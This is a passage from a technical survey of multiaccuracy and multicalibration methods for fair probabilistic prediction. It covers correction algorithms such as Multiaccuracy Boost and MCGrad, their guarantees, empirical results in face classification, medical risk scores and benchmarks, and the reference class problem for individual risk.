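The first correction creates new violations by raising the average prediction in A, in B and overall to 0.6, when the repayment rate in all three is 0.5. The second correction removes these violations and produces predictor 3, where the multiaccuracy loop stops. The multicalibration loop makes the same first two corrections, because everyone starts with the same score, and then continues until its predictions match the true rates. The multiaccuracy loop needs two corrections and the multicalibration loop needs six, while the proven upper bounds are 200 and 80,000.

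The starting point affects where the multiaccuracy loop ends. If the lender post-processes the predictions (0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.2), the loop changes nothing, because the averages in all five groups are already right. But their distance to p* is 0.04, four times that of predictor 3. The multicalibration loop would correct these predictions too.

The finished predictor is a list of corrections that the lender applies in order. A new A-steady applicant's score starts at 0.5, rises by 0.2 because the applicant is a steady worker with a score of 0.5, and then rises by 0.1 because the applicant is a member of A with a score of 0.7. Because the list is short, the predictor stays fairly simple no matter how many groups C contains. If a circuit of size s can check membership of any one group, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' predictor has size of order s/(α⁴γ).

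### Checking again without fitting noise

Suppose the lender's sample contains 25 A-steady applicants, of whom 17 repaid instead of the expected 20. The multicalibration loop may give them a score of 0.68. If it checks them again on the same sample, it will measure a gap of 0, although the real gap is 0.12.

This isn't a problem for the multiaccuracy loop if the sample is large enough, because the loop checks only groups fixed in advance. But score levels depend on earlier corrections, so a level may bring together people whose outcomes in this sample happened to be unusual.

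Drawing a fresh sample for each correction prevents this because the new records had no influence on the choice of level, but it multiplies the amount of data needed by the number of corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead reuse one sample with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the choice of levels. If the current average prediction for a level is close to the outcome rate, their private mechanism confirms the prediction. Otherwise, it returns a noisy estimate of the outcome rate.

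Confirmations add little to the required sample size, which grows with the square root of the number of estimates returned but only very slowly with the total number of questions. Every estimate leads to a correction, and the termination proof limits the number of corrections, so the algorithm can check a very large number of levels. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds when α, λ and γ are all 0.1 are 10⁵ samples if the levels were known in advance, 10⁷ with differential privacy and 10¹⁰ with fresh samples.

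### Multiaccuracy Boost

Kim and colleagues designed Multiaccuracy Boost for people who can query a finished classifier but cannot retrain it, such as customers of a commercial image-recognition service. The method requires a fairly small set of labelled records and a regression auditor like those used to check multiaccuracy.

1. Split the population into the people to whom the original classifier gives more than 0.5 and those to whom it gives 0.5 or less. This split never changes.
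2. On the whole population and on each of the two parts, train the auditor to predict the residual p(x) − y from a person's data, using a fresh sample in each round. Call its output h(x).
3. Find which of the three has the largest average of h(x)(p(x) − y). If that average is at most α, stop.
4. Otherwise, multiply the odds p(x)/(1 − p(x)) of everyone in that part by e^(−ηh(x)), where η is a small step size, and return to step 2.

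The update in step 4 is multiplicative, so predictions stay between 0 and 1, and those already near 0 or 1 move little. If h(x) is 1 and η is 0.1, a prediction of 0.5 falls to 0.475, while a prediction of 0.99 falls only to 0.989.

The proof that the algorithm terminates uses the log loss, which is the average of −log of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. With η = α/4, each round lowers this loss by at least α²/16, so there are at most 16/α² rounds for each unit of initial loss. The limit is therefore lower for a classifier that is already good. If α is 0.1, it is 480 rounds for an initial loss of 0.3 and about 1,100 for a predictor that starts by giving everyone a probability of 0.5. In Kim and colleagues' two tests on photographs of faces, seven and five rounds were enough.

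A variant converges faster by training the auditor on the slope of the log loss instead of the residual. For someone who had the outcome, the slope is −2 at a prediction of 0.5 and −10 at 0.1, while the residuals are −0.5 and −0.9, so confident mistakes count for more in the auditor's training. If the auditor can learn the slope well enough, the number of rounds grows with log(1/α) instead of 1/α².

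The split in step 1 protects groups that the original classifier already classifies well. Suppose half of a group has the outcome and the classifier is right about every member. Reversing all its answers would leave the group's average prediction unchanged, just as predictor 2 is multiaccurate despite ranking applicants backwards. But within each part of the split, it would produce the largest possible error.

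Kim and colleagues turn this into a "do-no-harm" guarantee. Suppose a group makes up at least a share γ of the population, the auditor checks both the group's membership function and its negative, and α is at most βγ. Then

new error rate in the group ≤ 3 × old error rate + 4β.

The error rate is the share of members whom the classifier gets wrong after rounding its predictions to 0 or 1. As in the earlier theorem on classification errors, a person's data must determine the outcome.

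The 3 comes from adding new errors to the original ones. Suppose the original classifier was wrong about a share τ of the group members it placed above 0.5. The rest have the outcome, so if the correction lowers the prediction for one of them to 0.5 or below, that prediction is too low by at least 0.5. Only overestimates for the share τ can offset these errors in the average, and they contribute at most τ. If the average may be off by b, the share of newly misclassified members is at most 2(τ + b). The original errors may also remain, so the total is at most 3τ + 2b. The same argument covers the members at 0.5 or below, and averaging the two results, weighted by the size of each part, gives the bound.

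If a group makes up 20% of the population and has an initial error rate of 2%, an α of 0.001 allows β to be 0.005, and the bound on the group's error rate after correction is 8%. The "no harm" guarantee would therefore allow the error rate to quadruple. Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and do not expect increases in practice, but in one of their face tests the error rate for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%.

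### What multicalibration does to accuracy

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' own guarantee concerns squared distance to p* instead of classification errors. For any existing predictor h, there is a predictor x that is multicalibrated on C to within α and satisfies

E[(x − p*)²] < E[(h − p*)²] + 6α.

To obtain x, they add h's score levels to the class as extra groups. Without these groups, multicalibration could discard the information in h. Suppose the lender has the predictions (0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2), whose distance from p* is 0.02, and requires only calibration over everyone. A constant prediction of 0.5 would meet that requirement, but its distance from p* is 0.05. Adding the two score levels, which are the steady and the casual workers, rules out the constant prediction and leads to predictor 3, whose distance is 0.01.

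They also prove that any large change must be an improvement. Apart from terms of order α and λ, the squared distance to p* falls by at least the squared distance between the old and new predictions. In the example, the fall and the squared distance between predictions are both 0.01. The result holds separately for each large score level of h, so the correction can't improve predictions at high scores while making them substantially worse at low ones. The result also extends to families of predictors. If the class contains the score levels of every predictor in a family, x does nearly as well as the best of them.

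The term 6α makes the stated guarantee weak at ordinary tolerances. At α = 0.01 it permits an increase in error of 0.06, more than the error of the constant 0.5 in the loan example. The termination proof gives a better reason to expect the corrections to preserve accuracy. If the loop starts from h instead of 0.5 and estimates the gaps well, every correction brings the predictions closer to p*.

### Gradient boosting with the prediction as a feature

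The basic loop makes one correction at a time and needs a list of groups. MCGrad, a method Tax and colleagues developed at Meta, needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard technique that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it.

As in the audit by regression, the current prediction is one of the trees' inputs. If F is the log-odds of the prediction and hₜ is the sum of the trees fitted in round t, the update is

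Fₜ(x) = θₜ · (Fₜ₋₁(x) + hₜ(x, pₜ₋₁(x))).

The factor θₜ is usually very close to 1. Boosting software deliberately takes small steps, which leaves the predictions slightly too close to the middle. A uniform stretch would correct this, but trees are bad at expressing one. Multiplying by θₜ applies the stretch directly, so many fewer trees are needed.

One round of correction is often not enough. After a round, the errors are nearly uncorrelated with every tree that uses the old predictions, but multicalibration is a requirement on the new predictions. The corrections may have given the same new score to people whose old scores differed, and MCGrad has not yet checked that combined group for errors. It therefore adds the new predictions as a feature and runs another round.

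More rounds also give the trees more opportunities to fit noise, so Tax and colleagues built in two main safeguards:

- MCGrad sets aside part of the data and stops before the first round that raises the log loss there. It then refits on all the data with that number of rounds. If even the first round makes the loss worse, it leaves the original predictor unchanged.
- Each leaf, meaning a set of people to whom a tree applies the same correction, must have a total of p(x)(1 − p(x)) of at least 20. This takes 80 people with a prediction of 0.5, but about 2,000 with a prediction of 0.01. Among a few hundred people at 0.01, there may by chance be nobody with the outcome, and without this rule the trees could push their predictions towards 0.

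The first safeguard protects the average over the whole population, while Multiaccuracy Boost's guarantee applies to each audited group. Neither covers changes in the population after the correction, and Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse when such changes occur.

### Convergence and early stopping

Tax and colleagues proved that further rounds of boosting do not increase the training loss, and that the multicalibration error is small when the predictions have almost stopped changing. They did not prove that the changes shrink to zero, which Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) did in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*.

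The argument resembles the termination proof for the basic loop. With a small enough step size, each round lowers the training loss by at least a constant times the squared change in the predictions. The loss can't fall below 0, so the squared changes have a finite sum, and the smallest change in T rounds is at most proportional to 1/√T. The multicalibration error on the training data has the same bound, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. This assumes that the trees in each round come close to the best possible fit. If their loss exceeds the best by ε, the bound on the error levels off at an amount proportional to √ε.

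Convergence can be much faster for squared loss. If the corrections available to the trees vary smoothly enough with the current predictions, each change is smaller than the last by at least a fixed factor. Ordinary trees don't satisfy this condition, because a tiny change in a prediction can move a person across a split. In experiments with such trees, the changes still shrank roughly geometrically on several data sets but levelled off on two others.

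Running more rounds can increase the error on new data. For log loss, Haimovich and colleagues bound the error in the population by the sum of two terms, one that falls with the number of rounds and one that rises because the predictor becomes more complex. With n records and q possible trees or other simple rules, the bound is smallest after about (n/q)^(1/3) rounds, where it is of order (q/n)^(1/6). Eight times as much data therefore justifies twice as many rounds, but halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. With a million records and 1,000 rules, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give 10 rounds and a bound of about 0.3, which is too loose to be a useful guarantee. The theorem also requires rules that vary smoothly with the prediction, so it supports the general principle of stopping early more than any particular number of rounds.

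In the experiments, the multicalibration error on the training data fell towards 0 over 20 rounds. On held-out data, the error reached its minimum within two rounds for the three data sets with at most 2,000 records, and at around round six for the two with more than 20,000. Further rounds raised the held-out error by up to about a third on the smaller sets. Shrinking the predictions slightly after each round made the stopping time less critical, but did not lower the minimum error.

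Haimovich and colleagues recommend choosing the number of rounds on held-out data. MCGrad does this using the log loss, which may reach its minimum in a different round from the multicalibration error. Stopping early also leaves some violations uncorrected, so the result needs a separate audit.

### When training alone is enough

All of these algorithms work because they can use any violation to lower the loss. If no small correction can noticeably lower a predictor's loss, the predictor has no large violations and doesn't need post-processing.

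Simple models usually don't achieve this. Predictor 3 has the lowest squared loss of any linear model built from the lender's five groups, but it is not multicalibrated. Adding 0.1 for members of A with a score of 0.7 would improve it, but the result would no longer be a linear model built from those groups, so training such a model can't produce it, however much data there is.

A neural network has room for such corrections, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. Take a network p with n nodes, and a test c with values between −1 and 1 that a small network of k nodes can compute from a person's data and the prediction p(x). Suppose p fails the test, so that E[c(y − p)] exceeds α. Adding αc to the prediction lowers the squared loss by

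E[(y − p)²] − E[(y − p − αc)²] = 2αE[c(y − p)] − α²E[c²] > 2α² − α² = α².

Attaching the small network to the large one makes this correction and gives a network of about n + k nodes. So if the best network of that size has a loss less than α² below that of the best n-node network, the best n-node network must pass every test of size k.

This must be true for most network sizes. Predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a loss of 0.25, so the lowest achievable loss starts at or below 0.25, and it never rises as networks grow. It can therefore have at most 1/(4α²) drops of α² or more. If α is 0.05 and k is 1,000, at most 100 of the sizes 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and so on can be exceptions, no matter how complicated p* is.

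The condition is that the loss is close to the lowest that a slightly larger network could achieve, in the population and not just on the training data. The loss need not be low in absolute terms. If every outcome were a fair coin toss, predicting 0.5 for everyone would be perfectly multicalibrated with a loss of 0.25. The theorem does not show that the usual training methods find a network that meets this condition, and it gives no guarantee for groups that only a larger network could recognize.

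*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ding and colleagues, 2025) relies on a similar condition. The method fits a single ensemble of trees with at most two successive splits, using group membership and the original prediction as inputs. As Tax and colleagues describe it, the guarantee holds if further fitting could reduce the squared loss only slightly. A practitioner can look for a failure of this condition by fitting another ensemble on top of the first and measuring the loss on held-out data. A clear drop in loss means that the first ensemble left errors that another could correct.

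## Results on real data

Corrections for multiaccuracy and multicalibration have reduced large errors in face classifiers, medical risk scores and commercial prediction models. On several common benchmarks, though, well-trained models already had little error in the groups that researchers checked, or a standard recalibration that ignored groups did about as well as these corrections.

### Face classification

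In 2018, Kim and colleagues tested Multiaccuracy Boost on a neural network that classified photographs of faces as male or female. They trained the network on CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs, and it correctly classified 98.4% of the CelebA test images. It did much worse on PPB, a small set balanced by gender and skin colour, where it misclassified 39.8% of dark-skinned women and none of the light-skinned men.

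The correction used 855 labelled photographs from PPB, and Kim and colleagues measured the results on 415 others. They ran a second test on LFW+a, whose demographic make-up resembles CelebA's. In both tests, the auditor used a numerical summary of each image, with no separate information about race or gender. However, gender was the outcome, so the errors the auditor learned to predict depended on it.

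The table gives error rates in percent. For comparison, Kim and colleagues retrained the network's last two layers on the same photographs, which requires access to the network itself.

| Group | PPB: original | PPB: corrected | PPB: retrained | LFW+a: original | LFW+a: corrected | LFW+a: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 21.6 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| Men | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
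| Dark-skinned (PPB) or black (LFW+a) women | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| Dark-skinned or black men | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Other women | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 23.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| Other men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

On PPB, the correction cut the overall error from 9.9% to 3.9%, but retraining cut it to 2.2% and did at least as well as the correction for every group in the table. On LFW+a, the correction did better than retraining for black women, and it could also do better overall when labelled photographs were especially scarce.

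Errors for men rose in both tests. The PPB test set has about 230 men, so the rise there is from one misclassified man to four and could be due to chance. On LFW+a, the number rose from about 40 to about 170 out of 5,400, while the number of misclassified women fell from about 330 to about 160. The extra errors for men offset most of the gain, and the overall error fell only from 5.4% to 4.9%. (Kim and colleagues print 4.1%, which doesn't fit their own rates for men and women.)

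The do-no-harm bound permits both increases in men's error rates at ordinary tolerances. With α at 0.01, it allows rates of up to 8.4% on PPB and 7.2% on LFW+a. So anyone who wants to protect a group that the original classifier already handles well has to measure that group's error after the correction.

The auditor's inputs also affected the results. Kim and colleagues gave the auditor image summaries from a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct faces. When they used the classifier's own internal features instead, the final error for dark-skinned women on PPB was 13.6% or 17.0%, depending on the layer. They suggest that a network trained only to predict gender may keep less information about features such as skin colour.

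The auditor can also help people diagnose a model's mistakes. In the first round on PPB, the photographs with the largest predicted errors were all of women, both black and white. In the second round, after one correction, they were all of dark-skinned women.

### Medical risk scores

The largest published test on medical data used two established scores, the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for bone fractures. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (2021), Barda, Yona and colleagues applied an adapted version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm to the records of 1,021,041 patients for PCE and 1,116,324 for FRAX. They defined subgroups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Before this adjustment, both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in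 a substantial portion of the subgroups.

The main measure was calibration-in-the-large, which compares a group's average predicted risk with its observed rate. The correction reduced the variance of this measure across subgroups by 98.8% for PCE and 94.3% for FRAX. The standard deviation therefore fell to about a ninth of its original value for PCE and a quarter for FRAX. These figures concern group averages, so they are evidence of better multiaccuracy but not of better multicalibration.

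*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review, reports that Barda and colleagues fitted the correction on 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%, and that every subgroup had at least 5,000 patients. If the true risk is 5%, the observed rate in a group of 5,000 typically differs from it by only 0.3 percentage points. All the patients came from Clalit, an Israeli health fund, so the test did not show whether the corrected scores would work elsewhere.

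In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (2025), Kapash, Barda and colleagues trained new models, corrected them for multiaccuracy on intersecting subgroups, and tested them on populations that differed from the original one. One experiment simulated a change of place and time, and the other simulated migration. Averaged over both experiments, the correction reduced the mean error in calibration-in-the-large in the new populations by 71.8% and the variance of that error by 70.7%. This supports the theoretical result that multiaccurate predictions can remain accurate after a population changes. The experiments aren't an independent replication, because three of the researchers also worked on the 2021 study.

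Simpler methods can also improve calibration in subgroups. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* evaluated a model in use at a New York hospital system. Logistic recalibration, which adjusts every patient's score with the same formula, improved calibration both overall and across patient subgroups. So if subgroup calibration improves after a multicalibration algorithm is applied, that doesn't prove the algorithm was necessary unless the study also tests a simple recalibration. In Barda and colleagues' data, simple recalibration would have changed little, because the scores were already well calibrated overall.

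### Tabular benchmarks

Standard recalibration methods pass every score through one curve, fitted to held-out outcomes. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) compared these methods with ordinary training alone and with two kinds of multicalibration algorithm: Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' basic loop, and a newer family that treats multicalibration as a two-player game and needs fewer samples in theory.

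Their tabular experiments used five data sets of roughly 10,000 to 200,000 records each, covering income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgage applications and medical visits. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups per data set, such as black women or married people over 60, and required each group to contain more than 0.5% of the records. In all, they ran the multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 trained models.

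The table gives the results for the smallest data set, the medical survey MEPS. The error is the calibration error in the worst group, smoothed over neighbouring scores.

| Model | Error: uncorrected | Error: basic loop | Error: game-based | Error: isotonic | Accuracy: uncorrected | Accuracy: basic loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 | 86.4% | 83.5% |
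| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 | 85.7% | 83.5% |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 | 71.4% | 83.5% |

For the first three models, neither multicalibration algorithm gave a statistically significant improvement. The other three began with much larger errors, and the basic loop reduced them all. Isotonic regression did nearly as well for naive Bayes but did not help the support vector machine or the decision tree on this data set. The loop's results are identical in every row, probably because the best setting reserved all the training data for the correction, so the original models played no role.

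The gains for the better-calibrated models were at most about 0.01 on the income, marketing and credit data, but 0.03 to 0.07 on the mortgage data. Hansen and colleagues think the mortgage gains were larger because ordinary training left more calibration error there, possibly because the task is harder. They repeated the tabular experiments with a second set of groups and reached largely the same conclusions.

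The corrections also had drawbacks. For a neural network on the mortgage data, calibration in the worst group was best when 40% of the training data went to the correction, while accuracy was best at 10%. Choosing the better-calibrated version lowered accuracy by about 2%. Using the same records for training and correction avoids this choice, but on the credit data it raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models. The best settings also varied between data sets and models, and a full search for one model took one to two hours with 100,000 records. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying a method such as isotonic regression first and then checking the worst group.

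Setting aside training data for a correction hurts small groups most. Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2024), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All*, studied this problem with neural networks on 80 census tasks, predicting income or employment in ten US states over four years. They used up to 81 groups at a time, up to 55 of which each made up less than 0.25% of the population. Their multicalibration step used 25% of the training data. Combining it with Mixup, which trains a network on weighted averages of pairs of records, raised the average ratio of balanced accuracy to multicalibration violation by up to 14.22%. The ratio doesn't show how much of that gain came from accuracy and how much from calibration. Fair Mixup, a variant designed to treat groups more equally, did worse than ordinary training in nearly every experiment.

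The choice of recalibration curve can matter as much as the choice between a curve and a multicalibration algorithm. Guy and colleagues recalibrated models that predict from census data whether a household owns a laptop. Isotonic regression reduced their combined multicalibration error from just under 0.05 to between 0.03 and 0.04, while Platt scaling raised it to about 0.4.

Kim and colleagues had obtained a more favourable result on income data in 2018. They trained a neural network on 27,145 people, corrected it with 3,017 others and tested it on 15,060. The error rate fell from 19.3% to 14.7%, and fell for every combination of race and gender they examined, although the data contained neither attribute. Separate networks for each of these groups, trained on the 3,017 people, had an error rate of 19.7%. They acknowledge that poor training of the original models may explain some of their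 gains, but doubt it explains all of them. They did not compare their method with a standard recalibration.

### Why MCGrad's benchmark results differ

Tax and colleagues say their results contradict those of Hansen and colleagues on whether isotonic regression is competitive and whether multicalibration trades off against predictive performance. They tested MCGrad on 11 public data sets, six of which have between 600,000 and 3.2 million records. Every method started from the same logistic regression. They measured error as the largest Kuiper statistic in any group, divided by that group's noise level.

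| Method | Average reduction, groups generated from all features | Average reduction, listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Single tree ensemble (Jin, Ding and colleagues) | 11.9% | 51% |
| Basic loop | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

MCGrad had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 data sets for the generated groups, but on only 5 for the listed ones. The tree ensemble and the basic loop received the listed groups as input, whereas MCGrad received only the features that define them. Its advantage is therefore clearest when the groups that matter are not known in advance. MCGrad was also much faster with 1,000 groups, taking about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with 1,292 for the tree ensemble and 5,019 for the basic loop.

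The two sets of experiments agree better on small data sets. MCGrad reduced the error by only 2.8% on MEPS and 4% on the credit data, the two smallest sets, but by 93% on an employment data set with 3.2 million records. Part of this difference comes from the error measure, which divides gaps by the noise level. A gap of the same size therefore counts about 17 times as much in the employment data as in MEPS, which leaves more measurable error to remove.

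Every method in this benchmark started from logistic regression, which can't represent most interactions between features. MCGrad adds boosted trees, which can represent them, and it improved the average log loss by 10.4%. A more flexible model would probably have improved the log loss without any attention to multicalibration, so we can't tell from this benchmark how much of the gain came from multicalibration and how much from the added flexibility.

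### Images and text

Hansen and colleagues found larger benefits for neural networks trained on images and text. The tasks included detecting cancer in tissue images, recognizing toxic comments and classifying product reviews. Some groups consisted of texts with particular words, such as comments that mention Muslims or reviews that mention books. The basic loop reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, and isotonic regression did so in four.

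For a vision transformer on tissue images, the loop reduced this error from about 0.07 to 0.02. For a network that classified reviews, the loop reduced the error from 0.094 to 0.047, compared with 0.078 for isotonic regression. However, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%. On toxic comments, isotonic regression did better, reducing the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while the loop reduced it to 0.043.

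The largest model in these experiments had 90 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. Detommaso and colleagues (2024) applied multicalibration to the confidence scores of language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They found that the standard algorithm was prone to overfitting, and added early stopping and bins that adapt to the data. According to Hansen and colleagues, the aim was better confidence scores overall, and the paper does not report results for protected groups.

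### Deployment at Meta

Tax and colleagues also report results from 147 models that serve live traffic at Meta. Seven of the paper's eight authors work there. Outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks but not the production tests. The researchers chose MCGrad's default settings using 35 internal data sets, so the method may work less well elsewhere without further tuning.

Tests on one platform's live traffic compared MCGrad with Platt scaling for 27 models. MCGrad did significantly better for 24 of them, and the platform adopted it for those. The models were already boosted trees, so the gains can't come simply from replacing a linear model with trees. Exact figures are available for four of the 27 models. Their area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well scores separate people with the outcome from the rest, rose by 1.4% to 33.4%.

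On a second platform, Tax and colleagues evaluated 120 models with and without MCGrad, and later repeated the exercise with 65 models.

| Measure | First period: models improved | First period: median change | Second period: models improved | Second period: median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 88.7% | −1.39% | 80.3% | −0.86% |
| Precision–recall area | 76.7% | +0.32% | 75.4% | +0.06% |
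| Overall calibration error | 86.0% | −53.8% | 86% | −58.2% |

The typical improvement was large for calibration and small for predictive performance. Some models got worse, and in the second period overall calibration error rose by at least 26% for a tenth of the models. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the worst cases from the two periods and traced most of them to mistakes by the engineers who set up the data, such as drawing training and test sets from different populations.

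These production figures cover overall calibration and predictive performance. They show that MCGrad was useful to the company, but they do not include calibration errors within groups. The evidence that MCGrad reduces those errors therefore comes from the public benchmarks.

### What separates the successes from the null results

The clearest difference between the models that gained from correction and those that did not is how much error they had in the groups beforehand. The face classifier misclassified 40% of dark-skinned women, and naive Bayes had a worst-group error of 0.287, whereas the three models that gained nothing on MEPS all had worst-group errors below 0.09 before correction. This fits the theorem by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues on networks whose loss is close to the best achievable.

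Large errors were more likely when a model was used on people unlike those in its training data, or when it lacked information that defined the groups. PPB had a very different mix of faces from CelebA. PCE and FRAX came from research on other populations, and neither uses socioeconomic status or immigration history, which Barda and colleagues could use in the correction. In Hansen and colleagues' tabular experiments, by contrast, the training and test records came from the same data set, and the models generally had the features that defined the groups.

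A single curve can lower a score that is too high in both A and B, but it can't correct predictor 3, whose errors at each score have opposite signs in the two groups. Correcting such errors requires group membership or related features. Errors also offset one another in Barda and colleagues' risk scores, which were accurate overall but wrong in many subgroups.

The amount of labelled data in each group also matters. The smallest groups in both Barda and colleagues' and Hansen and colleagues' studies were around 0.5% of the data, but this was 5,000 patients for Barda and about 55 people for Hansen, in MEPS. For the same reason, the correction in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* skips any part of a group that contains less than 0.1% of the sample. Larger errors take fewer labels to correct, which helps explain why 855 photographs were enough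 for the face classifier. Partial labels may help when full ones are expensive. Futami and Ishida found that correction with partial labels could improve calibration even for predictors trained on complete labels.

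## What a passing prediction says about one person

All of these results concern averages over many people, but a patient who hears "70%" wants to know about their own survival, which is a single event. None of the criteria determines what probability that patient should be given. A predictor can pass every permitted test and still give a particular patient a probability far from p*, and another passing predictor can give the same patient a very different one.

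### Many groups, many rates

In the loan example, the repayment rate is 50% among all applicants and in A, 70% among steady workers and 80% among A's steady workers. An A-steady applicant belongs to all of these groups, so a lender who derives individual probabilities from group rates could give this applicant 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem. The narrowest group looks like the right choice here because it has 250 members, but in detailed records it often contains only the applicant.

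Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers a life insurer that wants to know the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. The insurer could find people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking, diet, drinking and exercise, and use their death rate. But that rate depends on which characteristics the insurer matches, and it leaves out whatever else the insurer knows about Sam. Dawid sees little evidence that the rate would settle down as the insurer matched more characteristics, and such evidence is hard to gather because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. *The Specific Evidence Rule* objects on principle to narrowing the group that far, since a group with one member no longer has the generality that made it useful.

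Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects frequency interpretations of probability and versions of the other main interpretations, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. For instance, in one of Dawid's examples, someone judging the risk that a student, Karl, will fail statistics could use Karl's failure rate in other exams or other students' failure rate in statistics. Both rates are reasonable choices, but they will usually differ. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), Devanesan similarly argues that interpreting a patient's probability as a degree of belief does not tell a doctor which facts should determine it.

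### Starting from individual forecasts

Dawid also tries the opposite direction, starting with a forecaster who gives each person a probability based on a stated body of information. A checker compares the average forecast with the outcome rate in every set of people that someone could pick out using that information. If two forecasters pass all these checks over an endless sequence of people, their forecasts must converge, so group frequencies almost determine individual risks.

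However, a forecaster could change the probabilities for any finite number of people and still pass, so the theorem gives no definite value for Sam. It also doesn't show how to compute the forecasts. The values depend on the information the forecaster has. Among people whose risk is 0.4 based on a short file, a forecaster with longer files might give anything from 0 to 1, but these forecasts would average 0.4.

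A learner can achieve multicalibration, the finite counterpart of this requirement, but it no longer forces two forecasters to agree.

Dawid thinks that objective individual risks do not exist and that people should judge forecasts by outcomes. Dawid suggests that when a prisoner seeks parole, a court might deliberately base its forecast on only a few characteristics, perhaps fixed by law. This would make the forecast less specific to the prisoner but easier to check.

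### A model that the tests cannot refute

When a model that satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI) predicts 0.7 for a patient, the model has passed the permitted tests, but the 0.7 may still be far from the patient's true probability, p*. In the earlier case where outcomes are certain but no efficient algorithm can guess them, a model that predicts 0.5 for everyone passes even though 0.5 is far from p* for each person.

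More computing power would not always help. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) point out in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain looks the same as one where God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time.

A predictor that passed earlier tests may fail new ones once better records are available. Dwork and colleagues note that a genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but does not determine whether they can repay a loan. If a lender adds more relevant information to its files and the old predictions then fail, the lender can correct them without starting again. As with the correction algorithms described earlier, only a limited number of these corrections can occur.

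### Comparing predictions with p* itself

Prediction indistinguishability is the stricter requirement that no test can distinguish p from p* when it is also given the real outcome. If Nature is deterministic, passing one simple test requires p to be close to p*. The test rejects with probability equal to the distance between the outcome and the stated probability.

Dwork and colleagues prove a similar result for a Nature that is nearly deterministic. If p* differs by at most τ on average from a function that takes only the values 0 and 1, and the test's advantage is at most ε, then p is within 4τ + ε of p* on average. If τ is 0.01 and ε is 0.02, the limit is 0.06.

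When probabilities are further from 0 and 1, this test can miss large errors. In the loan example, where p* is (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4), it rejects p* 40% of the time. It rejects the predictions (0.9, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7) equally often, although they rank the applicants in B backwards. Squaring the distance solves this, because for any p*

E[(y − p(x))²] − E[(y − p*(x))²] = E[(p(x) − p*(x))²].

A test that rejects with probability equal to the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome therefore has an advantage equal to the mean squared distance between p and p*, so passing even this one simple test requires learning p*. For example, the test rejects p* 20% of the time and predictor 4, which gives everyone 0.5, 25% of the time. The 0.05 difference is predictor 4's mean squared distance from p*.

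### Passing tests without knowledge

Forecasting theorists usually want a test that someone who knows the true probabilities will almost certainly pass, whatever those probabilities are. This requirement also makes the test easier for an ignorant forecaster to pass. Suppose the test compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain. A forecaster who says 100% after every wet day and 0% after every dry one will pass in any climate, because the sum of the forecasts never differs from the number of wet days by more than one.

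Checking calibration at each score exposes this forecaster if wet and dry days alternate. But Roth and colleagues credit Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra with the first algorithm, published in 1998, that produces calibrated forecasts for any sequence of outcomes. It works even if an adversary who knows the algorithm chooses the outcomes, because it picks its forecasts partly at random. In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended this result far beyond calibration. He proved that for any test of this kind, some method that uses no knowledge of the weather passes at least as often as a true forecaster would in the least favourable climate. His proof does not construct the method.

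OI tests can be more demanding because they don't have to accept every possible Nature. A predictor has to match the acceptance rate for the actual Nature, and matching the rate for the least favourable one is not enough.

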